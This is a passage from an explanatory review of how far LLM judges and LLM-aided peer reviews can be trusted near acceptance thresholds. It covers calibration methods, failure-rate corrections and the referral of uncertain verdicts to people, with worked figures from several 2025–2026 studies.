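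This is the most direct evidence of an effect near the acceptance line, but it doesn't show that borderline papers were easier to push. The log-odds rose by 0.27 for the borderline group and 0.13 for all papers, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The borderline group was also one of seven groups, and it was not centred on the line, since 73.6% of its papers were accepted without an AI-assisted review.

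The effect is also larger than the extra 0.14 points would lead us to expect. With 3.8 reviews per paper, raising one review's score by 0.14 points raises the average by about 0.04. Sharma and colleagues estimate that each point in the average score adds 3.3 to the log-odds of acceptance. The higher score would therefore raise a paper's chance of acceptance by about 3 percentage points if that chance was even, and by less otherwise.

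Chance could explain the discrepancy, because the estimates have margins of error of about 2.7 points for all papers and 4.3 for the borderline group. Another possible explanation is that AI-assisted reviews persuade the area chairs, who recommend decisions, through their text as well as their scores. The matched papers may also have differed in ways that their scores and content did not reveal.

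Sharma and colleagues also measured how often individual reviews agreed with the final decision. A review agreed if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. The table groups papers by held-out score.

| Held-out score | Human reviews that agreed | LLM-aided reviews that agreed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 80.7% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 80.8% | 73.5% | 0.42 |
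| 5 | 75.0% | 69.5% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 76.0% | 74.9% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 78.8% | 79.2% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 79.9% | 74.6% | 0.30 |

Apart from the rare papers with a held-out score of 10, LLM-aided reviews fell furthest behind on weak papers, not borderline ones. The difference between weak and borderline papers is more pronounced in log-odds than in percentage points.

Equal leniency towards every paper could still produce this pattern. A lenient reviewer disagrees more often with rejections but less often with acceptances. ICLR rejected most papers in the lowest groups, so leniency there mainly created disagreements, while in the higher groups the two effects partly cancelled out. Among papers with a held-out score of 5, 92% of the LLM-aided reviews that disagreed with ICLR's decision gave favourable scores to rejected papers.

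Deciding which papers are borderline is also difficult. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that the score at which a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance varies by about 0.8 points between topics, so the same average score can be above that threshold in one topic and below it in another.

### Who uses an LLM, and what happens after the review

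Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A reviewer who is short of time may be more likely to use an LLM and less likely to find the flaw that would justify a score of 3. That reviewer would be lenient towards weak papers even without the LLM.

Random assignment can solve this problem. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at another large conference, ICML 2026, to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32.

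This is good evidence that the choice between these policies hardly matters for decisions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of LLM use itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. A detector classed 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. Because that difference is only 15 percentage points, the average score would rise by less than 0.04 even if LLM-written reviews gave scores a quarter of a point higher. The permissive policy also forbade reviewers to ask an LLM to assess the paper, though some did so anyway.

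Area chairs might recognise lenient reviews and discount them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the lower agreement between LLM-aided reviews and decisions shows that those reviews had less influence. But lenient reviews would disagree with more decisions even if area chairs gave every review equal weight. At the AAAI-26 conference, area chairs could see an AI-generated review of each of 22,977 papers, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). Every fully reviewed paper had one, so there is no comparison group for measuring how these reviews affected decisions.

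Area chairs use LLMs too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of LLM use in about half of the area chairs' written recommendations at ICLR 2025. Papers whose recommendations showed these signs had log-odds of acceptance 0.21 higher than other papers with similar scores, or about 5 percentage points for a paper with an even chance of acceptance. The published margin of error, ±0.01, is implausibly small for a study of this size, but the difference would still be distinguishable from zero with a more realistic margin of about ±0.1.

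The area chairs do not seem to have copied an LLM's verdicts. When GPT-4o was given the reviews of 230 of these papers, it recommended accepting 19% of them, while the conference accepted 47%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs more often when they have already decided to accept a paper, because an acceptance is easier to write up.

Another problem is that Sharma and colleagues had only the final scores, which came after reviewers' discussion with authors. Arbuzov and colleagues found that, among ICLR papers from 2025 that reached a decision, reviewers raised 30% of scores after the first round and lowered 1.5%. Reviewers who had scored a paper lower than other reviewers did were especially likely to raise their scores, and the resulting gain in agreement was almost entirely on accepted papers.

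Sharma and colleagues argue that discussion would, if anything, shrink the gap between LLM-aided and human reviews. But it may have shrunk the gap mainly on good papers, because harsh reviewers raised their scores. In that case, LLM-aided reviews could have been equally lenient towards all papers at first and only appear to favour weak ones in the final scores. Repeating the held-out comparison with first-round scores could test this.

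## Whether calibration repairs decisions at the pass mark

Human marks can show that a judge is too severe or compresses its scores, and they can also supply a correction. People mark a sample of the work, whose items are called anchors, and the pairs of human and judge scores yield a rule for adjusting the rest. Researchers have tested four main kinds of rule:

- An *offset* subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors from every score.
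- A *line* predicts the human mark from the judge's score, so it can stretch or shrink the scale as well as shift it.
- *Percentile matching* converts the judge's 30th percentile to the 30th percentile of the human marks, and so on up the scale.
- *Group calibration* makes separate corrections for different kinds of case, such as comparisons in which one answer is much longer.

An offset can't fix an error that varies with quality, and it can make decisions worse. The noise-free compressed judge from earlier gives each essay 35 points plus half its true quality, so with a pass mark of 70 it passes exactly the right essays. If the essays have an average quality of 50, the judge's scores average 60, so the offset subtracts 10 points from each score. An essay then needs a raw score of 80 to pass, which means a true quality of 90. A linear correction would recover the true quality exactly by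 doubling the raw score and subtracting 70. If the error doesn't change linearly with quality, only percentile matching or a more flexible curve can correct it.

None of the first three rules changes the order of the scores, so correcting the scores and then applying a pass mark has the same effect as moving the pass mark on the judge's original scale. If the judge ranks a bad essay above a good one, no offset, line or percentile table can pass the good one and fail the bad one.

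### A pass mark of 600 out of 1,000

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli tested the first three rules on the Brazilian practice essays described earlier. Each of the 200 trials used 100 anchors to fit the rules and 400 other essays to test them. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) averaged over the judges. It also shows, as shares of all essays, the wrong verdicts given by Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the low-cost judges.

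| Correction | Typical error, all judges | Wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Wrongly passed by Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Line | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Percentile matching | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

The offset removes most of the wrong fails, and 10 anchors are enough to cut the typical error to 167 points. But 26% of Nova Lite's verdicts are still wrong after the correction, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study is fit to make pass/fail decisions alone.

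At least 56% of the essays passed under the human marks, so passing every essay without using a judge would have misclassified at most 44%, fewer than the uncorrected judge did. If 70% passed under the human marks, passing every essay would have misclassified 30%, only slightly more than the corrected judge did.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the human marks, since each essay had only one. If those marks had a reliability of 0.7, even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would disagree with about 18% of the human verdicts at a pass mark near the median. Trained raters can agree more often than this. On one set of the American ASAP essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, only 4% of all essays failed with the first human rater but passed with the second. With the median uncorrected judge in place of the first rater, the share was 66%.

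Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of percentile matching to overfitting, meaning that it follows accidents of the 100 anchors. Overfitting may explain little of it. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their correlation with the judges' scores averages 0.515. If both follow bell curves, then with unlimited anchors the typical errors would be

$$\text{line: } 180\sqrt{1-0.515^2} \approx 154, \qquad \text{percentile matching: } 180\sqrt{2(1-0.515)} \approx 177$$

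These are almost exactly the published figures. Percentile matching spreads the corrected scores as widely as the human marks, even though the judges' scores correlate only loosely with those marks, so a wrong score can end up very wrong. But it gets the overall pass rate right, so it wrongly passes about as many essays as it wrongly fails. A fitted line pulls uncertain scores towards the average, which here is probably above the pass mark, so it passes too many essays.

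### What the slope of the line means

A line that predicts human marks from judge scores often has a slope below 1 because the judge's scores are noisy. Compression alone would give a slope above 1, since the line would have to stretch the scores back out.

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points. A judge that doesn't compress differences in quality, but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5, has a slope of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. If the judge also halves all differences in quality before making the same errors, its slope is 50/(25 + 25) = 1. A judge that badly compresses differences in quality can therefore look perfectly scaled.

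Morandi interprets a slope well below 1 to mean that the judge's scores are compressed towards the middle. The line fitted to Morandi's simulated judge had a slope of about 0.85. Combined with the correlation of about 0.9, this implies that the judge's average score rose by about 0.94 points for each point of the reference score. The scores were therefore hardly compressed overall, and noise accounts for the low slope.

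### Curves and groups

Morandi also tested a small neural network that can fit a curve. On 200 items not used to fit either correction, the uncorrected scores differed from GPT-4's 1-to-5 scores by an average of 0.74 points. A line reduced this error to 0.36 with either 100 or 1,500 anchors. The network reduced it to 0.34 with 100 anchors and 0.32 with 1,500, though these figures come from a single run on a judge that Morandi had designed with a curve no line could fit.

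The network adjusts scores without changing their order, so at a single pass mark it has the same limit as a straight-line fit. It could still help by placing the pass mark more accurately. Morandi did not count wrong passes or wrong fails.

Group calibration can change the order. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two answers a 60% chance of being the one people prefer, but people choose the longer answer in only 45% of such cases. Correcting that group switches the judge's choice to the shorter answer. Other pairs that the judge also gave 60% can keep their verdicts.

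*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies multicalibration, a version of calibration in which the judge's stated probabilities must match people's choices within every group and every band of confidence at once. The calibrator receives the judge's probability and a numerical summary of how the texts of the two answers differ. It then searches for groups with systematic errors, so nobody has to name the groups beforehand.

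The researchers tested the calibrator on five datasets of human preferences, using prompts left out of the fitting. The largest calibration error in any group fell by a median of 64% for answer position, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. This means some verdicts changed, because accuracy can change only when a corrected probability crosses 50%. Specifying which groups to check reduced the calibration errors further.

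The calibration method needs far more human labels than an offset does. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a collection of 73,900 comparisons but 13.4% on a collection of 709. The method also treats human choices as correct, so if people prefer padded answers, the calibrated judge will too. It covers only comparisons and has not yet been shown to repair a pass mark on a scoring scale.

### A crowded cut-off

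The damage from a small leftover error depends on how many items lie near the pass mark. Figures from *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate this. The benchmark gives AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. GPT-5.4 scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a weighted average gives a percentage. A run passes if it reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. The table shows how the pass rate changes with the cut-off, over 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and agent software. The last column compares the ranking of those combinations at each cut-off with their ranking at 85%, and a value of 1 means the order is the same.

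| Cut-off | Runs that pass | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0.868 |

Between 80% and 90%, moving the cut-off by one point changes the verdict on about 2.6% of runs, or 38 of the 1,463. A judge that scored every run 5 points lower would reduce the pass rate from 31.7% to 18.4% but hardly change the ranking. Someone choosing the best model could therefore ignore the error, but it would matter to someone deciding whether a particular piece of work is good enough.

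The judge is quite consistent. When Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 runs five times each, a run's score varied with a standard deviation of 1.41 points. At this density, that much variation would give about 4% of runs different verdicts on two scorings. Disagreement about one part of the work matters more. A task has 4.3 parts on average, so if they have equal weight, moving one part up or down a single step changes the total by almost 5 points. About a quarter of all runs scored between 80% and 90%, where one such step could change the verdict.

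Changing the judge can have a similar effect. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, had five LLM judges assess the same 500 customer-support conversations for each of 17 models. GPT-5.4 came first under every judge, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge to 58.6% with Gemma 4 31B. A pass required at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow, and GPT-5.4 averaged 3.51, so small differences in how strictly the judges scored could change many verdicts. Laskar and colleagues had no human labels for these verdicts, so their results don't show which judge to correct.

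### What averages can hide

A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor measure of its accuracy near the pass mark. Suppose that out of 1,000 essays, a judge gets all 900 clear cases right and guesses on the 100 borderline ones. It would agree with people on about 95% of all the essays but only about half of the borderline ones.

A judge's agreement rate also doesn't determine whether its errors are wrong passes or wrong fails. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by as much as 10 percentage points, as long as the true rate leaves room for it. The judge overstates the rate by the full 10 points if all its errors are wrong passes. If it makes both kinds of error, they can cancel, as they partly did for DeepSeek-V3 on the maths proofs.

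Correlation and reliability coefficients can also miss a judge's mistakes. In the checklist experiment, the judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, yet 4–10% of its verdicts were wrong, depending on the pass mark. Zhu also computed a standard reliability coefficient called KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist points separate good answers from bad. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it could not be used to detect the judge's mistakes. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

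Zhu's correct labels show that 25 of the 85 errors came from only 5 of the 130 checklist lines. Rewriting those five lines could fix errors that adjusting the total score cannot, because two answers with the same total may have earned their points on different lines.

### Correcting a failure rate without correcting verdicts

Some methods correct only the overall rate of failures, which is often what a safety team reports. The simplest formula uses two error rates: the share of real failures that the judge flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of good outputs that it flags (the false positive rate, FPR). Then

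$$\text{true failure rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a judge flags 80% of failures, 10% of good outputs, and 13.5% of all outputs, the true failure rate is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%. This formula doesn't identify which of the flagged outputs are failures.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) let the judge's two error rates differ between bands of its confidence. Within each band, they estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, using a small human-labelled set and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. They restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible, then average the estimates across bands. Compared with the best alternative, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 23% on toxic comments and by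 about 30% on unsafe chatbot replies when human labels were scarce.

The saving in human labels has a limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge agrees with the truth less often than the tested model succeeds, an unbiased correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. The limit applies most clearly where judging a task is about as hard as doing it. There it would affect the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

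A change in the judge's error rates can also bias the estimate. Suppose a push adds 0.3 to the log-odds that the judge flags any output. In the example above, it would then flag 84% of failures and 13% of good outputs, or 16.6% of all outputs. Someone who still used the old error rates would estimate a failure rate of 9.4%, almost twice the true 5%. Shen and colleagues prove that if a method holds the judge's error rates at wrong values, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, the false positive rate matters most. At a true failure rate of 5%, a small error in it biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the true positive rate.

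### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

The other way to repair decisions near a pass mark is to have people make them. This works if the judge's confidence is low where its verdicts are wrong or easy to push.

In the threshold model, a push that adds d to an item's log-odds can change its verdict only if the item ends up within d of the cut-off, so the confidence in the new verdict is at most 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For a push of 0.5 this limit is 62%, and a reviewer who rechecked every verdict below 62% confidence would see all the changed verdicts. For a push of 3 the limit is 95%, so strong pushes can produce wrong verdicts that look as certain as correct ones.

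Earlier results only partly fit this picture. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, irrelevant cues mostly flipped the verdicts the judges had been least confident about, but an invented citation also flipped confident ones. The study measured confidence before adding the cue or citation, whereas a reviewer in practice sees only the confidence afterwards. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, Qwen was almost equally confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it rightly accepted one.

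*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* gives another reason for caution. If a judge favours longer answers, its stated probability is too high for those answers, so its confidence doesn't fall where the bias acts. Calibrating the probabilities within groups before choosing which cases to refer should help with biases present in the human-labelled data. However, the paper's main experiments measure calibration and accuracy, not referral.

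For Sunkavalli's essays, a sensible referral rule would send almost all of them to human markers. A typical judge's score is still off by 154 points after linear correction. If these errors are normally distributed, the corrected score must be at least 253 points from the pass mark for the verdict to be 95% certain, which means above 853 or below 347. The corrected scores have a standard deviation of about 93 points, so with an average mark of 650, fewer than 2% of essays would be far enough from the pass mark. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.7 and the aim is to match true quality, the share rises to only about 6%.

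Rerunning the judge would give a misleadingly narrow range, because a judge's score for the same essay varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of only about 43 points. The judges mostly repeat their errors, so a school that referred essays whose verdicts changed between runs would miss most of the wrong verdicts.

Morandi suggests a different measure of uncertainty. The correcting network runs 40 times with random parts switched off, and people review the items for which its outputs vary most. But the typical variation was 0.02–0.03 points, while the average error was over 0.3. The network's only input in the experiment was the judge's score, so every essay with the same score would receive the same uncertainty. The method could therefore identify unusual scores but not ambiguous essays. Morandi did not test whether the reviews would improve decisions.

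### Pushes that the correction has not seen

Sunkavalli and Morandi tested their corrections on new items with the same sources of error as the anchors. The main experiments of Shen and colleagues and of the multicalibration study did the same. None of these tests introduced a push absent from the fitting data. The multicalibration study came closest to doing so, since its method reduced biases that nobody had named, but those biases were present in the examples it learned from.

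An old correction can fail badly when the judge changes. A school that kept its old offset when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 would mistake the 133-point drop in scores for a decline in its students' writing. Fitting a new offset to 100 essays removed the shift, with an error of at most about 13 points in 95% of trials. Changing the rubric can cause a similar error. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks (roughly −142 to +74 points), depending on the judge.

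Re-scoring a fixed set of essays can detect such changes. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's check would find four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays. The check would miss a push that appears only in new essays, such as students learning to add invented references. Detecting that would require people to mark a sample of the new essays.

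A correction that works well on average can increase the number of verdicts that a push changes. Suppose a severe judge's scores have a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 130. At a pass mark of 600, a push of 10 points flips about 1.6% of verdicts, because few scores are that high. Adding 150 points to every score moves the judge's average to the pass mark. Scores are most crowded around the average, so the same push then flips about 3.1%. The corrected verdicts may be much more accurate overall, but more of them are close enough to the pass mark to flip.
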